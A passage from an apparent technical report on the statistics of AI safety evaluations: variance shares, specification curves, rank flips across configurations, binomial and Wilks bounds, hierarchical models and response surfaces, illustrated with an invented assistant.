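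The effect of question format did depend strongly on the benchmark and the model. Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised the score by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, and lowered it by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 gained only 2.9 points and Opus gained 32.9, so the best of the five models changed from GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice version to Opus in the open-ended one.

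Gringras tested bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, but not dangerous capabilities. Gringras also built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving Opus 4.6 out reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### A small share can hide a large effect

In Gringras's data, the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The scaffold share is small mostly because of the total variance it is divided by, so it is weak evidence that scaffolds hardly matter.

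Each response is either safe or unsafe, and about 74% are safe, so the variance of the individual responses is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The pooled rates for the four deployment configurations (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009. Dividing the second variance by the first gives roughly 0.4%, close to the reported share. The same data imply one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions sent through map-reduce.

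The share of variance a setting explains depends on which variance is being measured. For the invented assistant, conversation length explains 40% of the variance among the eight failure rates, but the same effect of 4.25 percentage points would explain about 1% of the variance among individual safe and unsafe responses. A report that gives a variance share should therefore also give the effect in percentage points.

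### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory comes from educational testing, where examiners want to know whether a pupil's mark would survive a change of questions or markers. It treats each condition of a test as a sample from a larger set of acceptable conditions, and divides the variance of the scores accordingly. For comparing models, its main coefficient is

G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_δ)

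Here σ²_m is the variance of the models' true averages over all acceptable conditions, and σ²_δ is the error variance from models changing their relative positions between conditions. G is close to 1 if the same models do well on every benchmark, and close to 0 if the order changes completely with the benchmark. Averaging over more benchmarks reduces σ²_δ and so raises G.

For a composite score over the four benchmarks, Gringras estimates G at 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Taken at face value, this means that about a quarter of the variance in the composite reflects stable differences between models. But the estimate is based on only six models and four benchmarks, and the interval runs from useless to very good. Earlier versions gave G = 0.000, which encourages readers to conclude that composite safety scores contain no information. The October version supports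 the weaker conclusion that nobody has yet shown this composite to be reliable enough for deployment decisions. Even a high G would show only that the composite can rank models, not whether a particular model is within its limit.

### Specification curves

The factorial designs described so far vary how evaluators run or grade the test. Analysts can apply the same approach to their own choices, such as which items to exclude and how to treat unreadable answers. They recompute the result under every defensible combination of choices and plot the estimates in order of size, with a grid underneath showing which choices produced each one. The resulting plot is called a specification curve, and researchers developed it for findings that appear under one analysis but not another.

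Gringras reports two specification curves. The primary curve has 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models, and two ways of handling answers the software couldn't read. The measure is the odds ratio, the odds of a safe response under the scaffold divided by the odds when the model answers directly, so a value below 1 means the scaffold looks less safe. For map-reduce, the odds ratio ranges from 0.51 to 0.73 with a median of 0.62, and every specification is statistically significant. The second, exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 specifications, of which 256 include map-reduce. The odds ratio is below 1 in 249 of those 256, and the harm is statistically significant in 233.

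The critic scaffold's effect is less consistent across analyses. It slightly lowers measured safety in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the specifications in the exploratory curve show a significant improvement. A reader who saw only one of these analyses would have no reason to doubt the direction of the effect.

The 18 specifications reuse the same responses, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 18 separate experiments would be. They are also only a small fraction of the 1,000 to 2,000 specifications that Gringras planned for.

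Fogliato and colleagues extended the curve to the test itself, varying the type of conversation, the model that played the user, the judge, and how much evidence the judge needed before calling something deceptive. GPT-5.5's baseline score was 82%. Repeating the conversations with nothing changed gave scores from 82% to 87%, which they treat as the noise floor. Changing the simulated user raised the score above 90%, and changing the judge gave scores from 80% to 95%, so both choices shifted the score by more than the noise. They note that such an analysis is only as informative as the alternatives it includes.

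### Rankings that depend on the configuration

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether configuration alone can change which of two models looks safer. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five benchmarks related to bias, truthfulness, toxicity and refusals. They combined four prompt templates, three ways of sampling, three numbers of worked examples in the prompt and two scoring methods. Free-form scoring, which extracts an answer from the text the model writes, gives 36 configurations. The other method compares the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate answer and works only with greedy decoding, so it adds 12. Four benchmarks therefore have 48 configurations each and the fifth has 12, for a total of 612 combinations of model, benchmark and configuration.

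For two models, the rank-flip rate is the share of configurations that go against the majority verdict:

rank-flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / N

N₊ counts the configurations where the first model scores higher, N₋ counts those where the second does, and N counts all configurations. The rate is zero if the ranking never reverses, and it can't exceed 50%. The table gives the pair of models with the highest rate for each benchmark.

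| Benchmark | Configurations against the majority | Rank-flip rate (%) | Orderings of the three models found, out of 6 | Variance share of interactions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 23 of 48 | 47.9 | 5 | 41.0 |
| BBQ | 21 of 48 | 43.8 | 4 | 44.8 |
| ToxiGen | 17 of 48 | 35.4 | 5 | 48.4 |
| XSTest | 14 of 48 | 29.2 | 6 | 53.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 of 12 | 25.0 | 3 | not calculated |

On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any ranking of the three models by choosing the configuration. On TruthfulQA, Qwen's score ranges from 14.0% to 69.3% depending on the configuration, and in the pair of models whose order is least stable, each model's chance of ranking higher is close to 50%.

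Li and colleagues calculated the interaction shares for four benchmarks, using only the free-form configurations. On all four, the interactions explain more of the variance than the settings' main effects combined, so varying one setting at a time would have missed much of the variation. These are shares of the variance between configuration scores, so they are not comparable with Gringras's 0.5%. Ratios of the shares are even less reliable. On ToxiGen, the settings explain 14.9 times as much variance as the choice of model, but resampling the configurations gives ratios from 3.2 to 249, because the ratio divides by the models' share, which is only 1.8%.

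Some of the reversals come from comparing different measurements. With only free-form configurations included, TruthfulQA's rank-flip rate falls from 47.9% to 36.1%, and among the 12 probability-scored configurations the ranking never changes. The rate also treats any difference between two models' scores as a difference in rank, however small. Each cell has only about 295 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and some of the reversals must be between models whose scores are too close to distinguish. Li and colleagues checked this on TruthfulQA by rerunning four configurations on three subsets of the questions, and no ranking reversed. They did not repeat the check on the full grid.

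A software fault can also look like an interaction between settings. An earlier version of the code cut off the ends of long prompts, including the question, and this affected prompts with five worked examples the most. Fixing this and seven other faults changed the score in one cell by 51 points.

The paper also has a case study of three popular evaluation packages. With the same model and nominally the same configuration, Qwen scored 46.0% on TruthfulQA in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in Stanford's HELM and 67.7% in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, a gap of 21.7 points. Only two of the packages include BBQ, and they gave scores of 91.0% and 68.3%, a gap of 22.7 points.

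The packages partly measure different things, so these gaps are not all error. On TruthfulQA, the first package compares the probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM joins each answer to the question and ranks the results. Each package also drew its own 300 questions, so the questions may have differed. The case study can't show how much each difference contributes, but it shows that two laboratories can report the same settings while running different tests.

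### Pass or fail

A comparison with a limit turns each score into a pass or a fail. Li and colleagues measure how often two configurations of the same test would lead to different decisions. If a share p of n configurations pass, the share of pairs that disagree is

disagreement = 2n / (n − 1) × p(1 − p)

Six of the assistant's eight configurations pass, so p is 0.75 and the disagreement is 16/7 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 43%. Counting pairs gives the same result, because each of the 6 passes disagrees with each of the 2 failures, which makes 12 of the 28 possible pairs. Two evaluators who chose different configurations at random would reach opposite decisions 43% of the time. In the SafetyRepro grid, with an illustrative pass mark of 70%, the disagreement for Qwen on BBQ is 49.6%.

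The formula measures consistency, not safety. The disagreement would be zero with a limit of 13%, because all eight of the assistant's configurations would pass, and also with a limit of 1%, because all eight would fail.

### How far a grid can support a safety claim

Of the designs described so far, only a full factorial could show that the assistant stays within its limit across the whole tested range, because it tests every combination. It is rarely practical for more than a few settings. Ten settings with two levels each require 1,024 runs, or about half a million responses at 500 cases per run. With three levels each, they require 59,049 runs.

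Large grids also produce false alarms. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 4% in every configuration, the limit is 5%, and each run has 500 cases. The measured rate will exceed the limit by chance in about 11% of runs, so a grid of 64 configurations would produce about seven false alarms. An evaluator who finds a configuration over the limit should therefore test it again with fresh cases before reporting a breach.

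The opposite problem arises when the evaluator wants to show that every configuration is safe. With 500 cases, a run supports the claim that the failure rate is below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence, only if it has 16 failures or fewer. A system with a true failure rate of 2% will meet this limit in about 97% of runs, but if the 64 runs are independent, it will meet the limit in all of them only 19% of the time. To keep such a system from usually failing in at least one configuration, the evaluator needs more cases per configuration as the grid grows, in addition to running the extra configurations.

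Another weakness is that the result depends on which levels the evaluator chooses. In the SafetyRepro grid, leaving out the highest temperature, 0.7, removes one of XSTest's six orderings, and leaving out the template that asks for step-by-step reasoning lowers the rank-flip rate on CrowS-Pairs from 25% to zero. For a setting such as conversation length, testing only two levels also gives no information about the lengths between or beyond them.

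Variance shares are the least useful part of the output for judging a safety margin. If every failure rate in the invented example were a tenth as large, the worst would be 1.2% and the assistant would pass easily. If every rate were 5 points higher, it would fail in all eight configurations. The shares would be the same in both cases. A setting with a small share can still determine whether the assistant passes. The system prompt explains only 5% of the variance, but if the limit were 10%, an assistant with tools and long conversations would pass with the prompt (9.0%) and fail without it (12.0%).

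A decision about the limit should be based on the failure rate for every configuration in the grid, with its uncertainty. These rates show that the assistant is safe with either long conversations or tools, but unsafe with both. The shares are more useful to the engineers, who would see from them that they should work on that combination first. But the figures of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.23 hold only if all eight configurations count equally, and real use is seldom spread so evenly.

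## Putting probabilities on the settings

In a probabilistic analysis, evaluators assign a probability distribution to the settings and report the resulting distribution of failure rates. This lets them weight each configuration by how often people use it and study many more settings than a full grid could cover.

### From a distribution to a verdict

The evaluator first decides what the probabilities describe, such as the share of conversations that will take place under each configuration. They then give the settings a distribution, including any tendency for two settings to occur together, draw configurations from it and run the test under each one. The usual summaries are the mean failure rate, a high percentile of the failure rate, and the probability that a randomly drawn configuration has a failure rate above the limit.

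The invented assistant has only eight configurations, so its evaluator can skip the random draws and weight every row exactly. Suppose 20% of conversations are long (A), 30% have tools (B), 10% lack the system prompt (C), and these are independent. Then the share of conversations that are long, have tools and include the system prompt is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 5.4%.

| Configuration | Failure rate (%) | Share of use (%) | Cumulative share (%) |
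|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2.0 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| B | 2.5 | 21.6 | 72.0 |
| A | 3.0 | 12.6 | 84.6 |
| C | 3.0 | 5.6 | 90.2 |
| B+C | 3.5 | 2.4 | 92.6 |
| A+C | 4.0 | 1.4 | 94.0 |
| A+B | 9.0 | 5.4 | 99.4 |
| A+B+C | 12.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 |

With equal weights, the mean is 4.875%, just under the 5% limit, even though a quarter of the configurations exceed it. With the usage weights, the mean falls to 2.79%, well under the limit, but 6% of use is still in configurations above it. The 95th percentile (the lowest rate that covers at least 95% of use) is 9.0%, while the 90th is 3.0%. An evaluator could therefore pass or fail the same assistant, with the same data and weights, by choosing a different summary.

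The mean is the right summary for estimating the total number of failures. If each test case represents one conversation, the assistant would fail about 27,900 times in a million conversations, and a fifth of those failures would come from the 6% of use where its failure rate is above the limit. The percentile and the probability of exceeding the limit are better for a regulator who wants nearly every user to have a system that meets the limit. Decision-makers should choose which summary to use before they see the results, since otherwise a developer can pick whichever one lets the system pass.

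None of these summaries includes the severity of a failure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside averages, because a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one with frequent harmless failures.

### Drawing configurations at random

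When there are too many configurations to run them all, Monte Carlo sampling replaces the full list with random draws. If a share q of use lies above the limit, estimating q from N draws gives a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/N), ignoring noise in the failure rates. For q = 6% and 200 draws, that is 1.7 percentage points, regardless of how many settings the product has. But a small sample can easily miss the dangerous configurations. Twenty draws from the assistant's distribution would include neither of them 29% of the time.

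The evaluator also has to decide how to divide the budget between more configurations and more cases per configuration. With C randomly drawn configurations and n independent cases in each, the standard error of the mean failure rate is

SE = √(σ²_b / C + σ²_w / (C × n))

Here σ²_b is the variance of the true failure rate between configurations, and σ²_w is the average variance of a single safe-or-unsafe outcome within a configuration. For the assistant, σ²_b is 2.97 squared percentage points and σ²_w is 268. The table shows three ways to divide 3,000 responses.

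| Configurations | Cases in each | Standard error of the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1.75 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.30 |

Drawing a fresh configuration for every case gives the most precise mean, but it can't give a percentile, because a configuration tested on a single case has a measured failure rate of either 0% or 100%. Even with 50 cases, the measured rate for a configuration with a true rate of 2% has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Evaluators can estimate average safety over many settings with fairly few cases, but a percentile requires many configurations and many cases in each.

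### What a test without failures leaves open

The exact binomial bound gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a result. For x failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound p_U is the rate at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) of C(n, k) × p_U^k × (1 − p_U)^(n − k) = 0.05

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. For 16 failures in 500 cases, the bound is just under 5%, which is why the cut-off in the previous section is 16.

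With no failures, only the first term remains, so (1 − p_U)^n = 0.05 and p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A system with no failures in 300 cases could still have a failure rate of about 1%, and a test of that size is of little use for studying much rarer failures.

The usual error bar has zero width when a test finds no failures, as if the evaluator had proved that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against these normal-approximation intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. One of its examples is a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. If a safety test of that size finds no failures, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 14%.

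Both bounds require independent cases, but many tests contain groups of related ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of such grouping with a small mathematics model and a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on tests of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on tests of ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

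Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect,

deff = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. Dividing the number of cases by deff gives the number of independent cases they are worth. Qiu's ρ was 0.74, so deff for groups of ten is 7.7, and 100 problems are worth about 13. Suppose a safety test consists of 30 harmful requests in ten wordings each, and the wordings are as closely related as Qiu's variants. The 300 cases are then worth about 39, and a result without failures supports a bound of roughly 7% instead of 1%.

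Other tests need a much smaller correction. In Qiu's data, coding tasks from the same software repository had a median ρ of 0.034. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark and raised it by only 10% on another. Evaluators therefore have to estimate ρ for their own test. Qiu did this with a small pilot on separate questions, and the widened intervals contained the true average score 93% to 98% of the time.

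### Fifty-nine random configurations

Wilks's formula gives a bound on a high percentile without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Let q be the 95th percentile of the failure rate over all use. A randomly drawn configuration falls below q with a probability of at most 0.95, so N independent draws all fall below it with a probability of at most 0.95^N. In every other case, the largest of the N failure rates is at or above q. For 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

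1 − 0.95^N ≥ 0.95, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

which rounds up to 59. The same arithmetic shows that 59 test cases without a failure support a failure rate below 5%. Wilks's formula applies it to whole configurations. If none of 59 random configurations exceeds the limit, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of use lies above it.

An evaluator who wants to rely less on one extreme result can use the second-largest value instead, which takes 93 runs. *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks' method*, from the documentation for the statistics package OpenTURNS, describes how to use the general formula to find either which ranked result to report for a given number of runs or how many runs a given rank requires.

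Nuclear engineers use the method for computer simulations of accidents. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. The bound can be very loose. *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) reports a 59-run value of 2.313 for the 95th percentile of a standard normal distribution, which is 41% above the true value of 1.645.

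The result also varies a lot between samples. Hessling (2016) describes this as a drawback of an apparently simple method in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*. In nine samples out of ten, the largest of 59 runs lies between the 95th and the 99.9th percentile. For the invented assistant, about two-thirds of evaluators would report a largest rate of 9%, 30% would report 12%, and 3% would see no rate above the limit.

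AI test results are also noisy. A simulation normally returns the same output for the same inputs, but an AI evaluator can only estimate each configuration's failure rate, so the largest of 59 measured rates reflects both real differences and luck. As in a large grid, this can produce a false alarm. If the true rate were 4% in every configuration and each run had 100 cases, the largest measured rate would typically be about 9%.

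Noise can also make the bound too low. With five cases in each of 59 configurations and a true failure rate of 0.5% in each, the evaluator would see no failures about 23% of the time. The reported bound on the 95th percentile would then be zero, which is below the true value, and this error would occur far more often than the 5% the formula is supposed to allow. To use the formula soundly, the evaluator needs either enough cases per run to make the noise small compared with the margin or a model that estimates the noise separately.

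### Separating items, runs and configurations

A hierarchical model estimates several sources of variation at once. For a safety test, it could take the form

logit(p_icr) = μ + a_i + b_c + d_ic + e_cr

Here p_icr is the probability that the system fails on item i, under configuration c, in run r. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. μ is the overall level, a_i is the effect of the item, b_c is the effect of the configuration, and d_ic is any additional effect specific to that item under that configuration. e_cr is the effect of anything shared by all the responses in a run, such as the provider's software that day. The model treats the effects of each type as draws from their own distribution, usually normal, and the standard deviations of those distributions show how much variation comes from items, configurations and runs.

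The evaluator needs to run at least some configurations more than once. If every configuration has only one run, no statistical method can distinguish an unsafe configuration from one that got a bad result by chance.

Hierarchical models also improve estimates from small samples by partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards the average of its group. Suppose a configuration fails in 3 of 20 cases, or 15%, while the others in its group average 3%, and the model gives that average the weight of 100 cases. The pooled estimate is (3 + 3)/(20 + 100), or 5%. If the same 15% failure rate came from 75 failures in 500 cases, the pooled estimate would be 13%.

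Partial pooling can hide the exceptions an evaluator is looking for. It treats a surprising result from a small sample as mostly luck, but in the assistant's case the configurations that combine long conversations with tools really are far worse than the rest. The evaluator can reduce this risk by giving that combination its own term in the model, or by running more cases wherever the raw rate is high.

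Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) fit such models with Bayesian methods in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The analyst states a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that the true rate is above a limit. They illustrate the need for this with a hypothetical 25% threshold for a worrying capability. A rule based on the score alone would treat 24.9% and 25.1% as opposite results, even though the lower score is hardly more reassuring.

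One of their worked examples also shows how easily an average can end up with weights that nobody chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because the reasoning benchmarks have more questions. The hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two, at about 66%, with a wide interval because the two scores differ so much. Equal weights for coding and reasoning may also be wrong for a particular product, but at least the analyst has stated them.

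Luettgau and colleagues ran several AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 agent tasks, with about ten repeats per task, and tested two of them at several settings of reasoning effort. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%, so they used a statistical model that gives each task its own success rate, with separate effects for task difficulty and reasoning effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software fits statistical models of this kind to logs from Inspect.

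Their rule for comparing two results treats performance as equivalent when the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. The rule needs care in a safety case, because a configuration with only 20 cases has a very wide interval and could count as equivalent to a well-measured base case merely for lack of data.

### Which population the interval covers

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) applies hierarchical models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It separates two quantities that people often confuse when they report a single score: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark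 might have contained.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have nearly the same estimate but need different intervals. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST notes that the common method, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The hierarchical model gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the common method does, but requires more assumptions about the data.

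It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and one on logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, their results on the table task were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. The Princeton researchers explain that this matters for deployment because an agent can be kept away from the tasks it fails only if it fails on the same ones each time.

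Asking the same question repeatedly reduces only the variance that comes from the model answering it inconsistently. In an example from Miller where question difficulty varies uniformly, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variance between questions.

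Generalized accuracy extends a result to new questions but not to new settings. To cover new settings, the evaluator also has to sample configurations and treat their effects as random. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* fits a model with a random effect for each prompt and estimates the effect of search access separately. An evaluator can use this model to compare results with and without search, but not to predict results with a tool the study didn't include.

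Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, do model a distribution over one setting, the prompt template. Their method, PromptEval, starts with a pool of templates and asks only a small, balanced sample of the possible template-question pairs. It then fits

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

where θ_i measures how well template i works and β_j how hard question j is. The fitted formula fills in the missing answers, which gives an estimated score for every template and hence the whole distribution of scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, PromptEval estimated percentiles across 100 templates for the cost of about two ordinary single-template evaluations.

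PromptEval estimated the median accurately with 200 responses per subject, but it needed more for the extreme percentiles, which matter most to a safety margin. Its formula also has no term for interactions between templates and questions. If one template makes a model comply with chemical-weapons requests but has no effect on other requests, PromptEval would spread that effect over all the requests and could understate the danger. It also gives every template in the pool the same weight. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to decide which prompts belong in the pool, and that decision is the main weakness of any probabilistic analysis.

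### Where the probabilities come from

Before release, nobody has observed how people use the product. The 20%, 30% and 10% in the assistant's example are guesses, and so is the assumption that they are independent. People who give an assistant tools may well have longer conversations with it. If every long conversation involved tools, 20% of use would exceed the limit instead of 6%. Stating results to a decimal place can make such guesses look like measurements.

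Usage also changes after release, so a verdict that was correct at release could become wrong even if the model stays the same. Suppose the deployer gives every user tools and one in ten conversations still lacks the system prompt. If a share a of conversations is long, the assistant's mean failure rate is 2.6% + 6.7% × a, which exceeds 5% once more than about 36% of conversations are long.

A reasonable response is to report several distributions instead of defending one.

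| Assumed use | Long, tools, no prompt (%) | Mean failure rate (%) | 95th percentile (%) | Use above the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly short chats | 10, 10, 5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Original guess | 20, 30, 10 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Equal weights | 50, 50, 50 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 25 |
| Mostly long tasks with tools | 60, 80, 10 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 48 |

The assistant passes on the mean in three of the four cases, but on the 95th percentile only in the first. Even without knowing which row is right, a decision-maker can see that approval should depend on keeping long conversations with tools rare or making them safer.

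Evaluators can also use intervals in place of exact probabilities. Suppose they trust the three individual shares but don't know how often long conversations and tools occur together, and still treat the missing system prompt as independent of both. The mean failure rate then lies between 2.45% and 3.59%, so it passes whatever the overlap. The share of use above the limit lies between 0% and 20%, so they can't support a claim about it until they know more about how often long conversations and tools occur together.

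Usage data can partly show how often each setting occurs. A developer can count long conversations and tool calls in an earlier product before release and in the new one afterwards. If the evaluator has kept a separate failure rate for each configuration, they can update the analysis by changing the weights, without running new tests. New weights don't help when users adopt a tool or a style of working outside the tested range, and an attacker's choices don't follow the frequencies of ordinary use. NIST's *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (March 2026) describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings, in addition to evaluating them before deployment.

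### A narrow interval around the base case

Many evaluations still report no uncertainty, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes as part of the status quo. Adding a confidence interval is an improvement, but readers can easily assume it covers more than the one configuration tested. With 20,000 cases, the 95% interval for the assistant's base case would run from about 1.8% to 2.2%, which excludes the usage-weighted mean of 2.79%.

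The same confusion can arise over what counts as the sample. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who points out that even the sample size is ambiguous in a test with three topics, 150 questions, ten responses per question and one trained model. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends rerunning a computation from different starting points, but says the resulting spread is roughly a lower bound on one part of the uncertainty. Rerunning an evaluation with new random seeds has the same limitation, because the wording, tools and judge stay fixed. NIST acknowledges in its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format".

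In Qiu's coding results, when all 40 tasks in a test came from a single repository, Qiu resampled whole repositories to estimate the uncertainty, and none of the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score. With one repository, there was no variation between repositories to resample. An evaluator who has tested only the base case likewise has to test other configurations before estimating how much they differ.

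## Fitting a response curve or surface

A response surface is a fitted formula that predicts the failure rate from the settings. It also gives predictions for untested configurations, so an evaluator can use it to estimate where the failure rate crosses the limit. When only one setting varies, the surface is a curve.

### Box and Wilson's method

The method comes from the chemical industry. In 1948 the statistician George Box joined the British company ICI, whose engineers ridiculed his suggestion that designed experiments might improve their processes. As Box (1999) recalls in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, they had already begun a few very large factorial experiments, planned entirely in advance, but gave up when the early results suggested that they had chosen the wrong factors and ranges. In 1951 Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson published an alternative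 that uses the results of each small batch of runs to choose the next.

The experimenter starts with a two-level design and fits a first-order formula:

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here ŷ is the predicted result, the x's are the settings, and the β's are coefficients estimated from the data. If this fits badly, the experimenter adds interaction and squared terms. With two settings, the second-order formula is

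ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₁x₁² + β₂₂x₂²

The squared terms let the surface bend, but estimating them takes at least three levels of each setting. NIST's *Response surface designs* points out that a full three-level grid for four settings needs 81 runs, although the formula has only 15 coefficients. A central composite design needs only 25 runs. It keeps the 16 two-level runs and adds one in the centre and two along the axis of each setting. The centre run alone can reveal curvature but can't show which setting causes it. Settings that are either on or off don't need squared terms, because there is nothing between the two levels.

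The experimenter then checks the formula. A lack-of-fit test compares the formula's errors with the variation between repeated runs, and extra runs at interesting points test its predictions directly. The package described in *Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm* generates the designs, runs the lack-of-fit test and draws contour plots of the surface.

Box and Wilson (1951), in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*, recommended their methods for fields "where experimentation is sequential and the error fairly small". AI evaluators can easily run experiments in sequence, but their error is small only if each run has many cases. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test that had too few cases for fitting a surface, though it was designed for a different purpose. Llama 3.1 8B received one request, for ways to rob a bank, at five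 temperatures and two values of top-k, the number of most likely words the model can choose from. At a temperature of 1.0, the measured harmful rate was 8.6% with a top-k of 10 (interval 2.4% to 20.7%) and 2.5% with a top-k of 20 (interval 0.1% to 13.1%). A formula fitted to those numbers would include an interaction between temperature and top-k, but the intervals are wide enough that the difference could easily be noise.

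### The assistant's surface

To fit a surface to the invented assistant, we code each setting as −1 or +1. Conversation length is a (+1 for long), tool access is b (+1 for tools), and the system prompt is c (+1 if removed). The first-order fit to the eight failure rates, in per cent, is

ŷ = 4.875 + 2.125a + 1.875b + 0.75c

The constant is the average failure rate. Each coefficient is half the main effect in the factorial analysis, because going from −1 to +1 is a change of two units. Adding the interaction between long conversations and tools gives

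ŷ = 4.875 + 2.125a + 1.875b + 0.75c + 1.625ab

| Configuration | True rate (%) | First-order prediction (%) | Prediction with the ab term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| A | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| A+B | 9.0 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| A+C | 4.0 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| B+C | 3.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| A+B+C | 12.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 |

With a limit of 5%, the first-order formula wrongly puts A+C and B+C over the limit and understates the worst configuration by more than two percentage points. It can't represent a danger that appears only when tools and long conversations occur together, so it adds part of that danger to every configuration with either of them. Including the ab term puts all eight configurations on the correct side of the limit.

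Fitting a first-order model by least squares to the log-odds of failure, the scale used in the previous section's hierarchical model, fixes only part of the problem. It lowers the prediction for B+C to 4.4%, but the prediction for A+C is still a false alarm at 5.2%.

The second formula has five coefficients for eight data points, so a close fit is weak evidence that it predicts well. A better check is to leave out each configuration in turn, refit the formula to the other seven and predict the missing one. With the ab term, all eight predictions are still on the correct side, although A+B+C comes out at 10.0% instead of 12.0%. The first-order formula does much worse, with four false alarms and a predicted failure rate of −1.75% for the base case.

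Sampling noise makes the verdicts less certain. With 500 cases per configuration, the prediction of 4.3% for A+C has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it is only about one standard error below the limit. Measuring A+C directly with the same 500 cases would give a standard error of 0.9 points. The surface is more precise because it also uses the other runs, but it introduces some bias if the formula is slightly wrong.

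### Where the surface crosses the limit

Conversation length is really a number, so the evaluator can ask how long a conversation can get before the assistant exceeds the limit. Suppose "short" meant 10 messages and "long" meant 70. A conversation of m messages then has a = (m − 40)/30. With tools and the system prompt in place, the formula reduces to

ŷ = 6.0 + 3.75a

which reaches 5% at a = −0.27, or 32 messages. Without the system prompt it becomes 7.5 + 3.75a and reaches 5% at 20 messages. Without tools, the predicted rate stays below 5% over the whole tested range.

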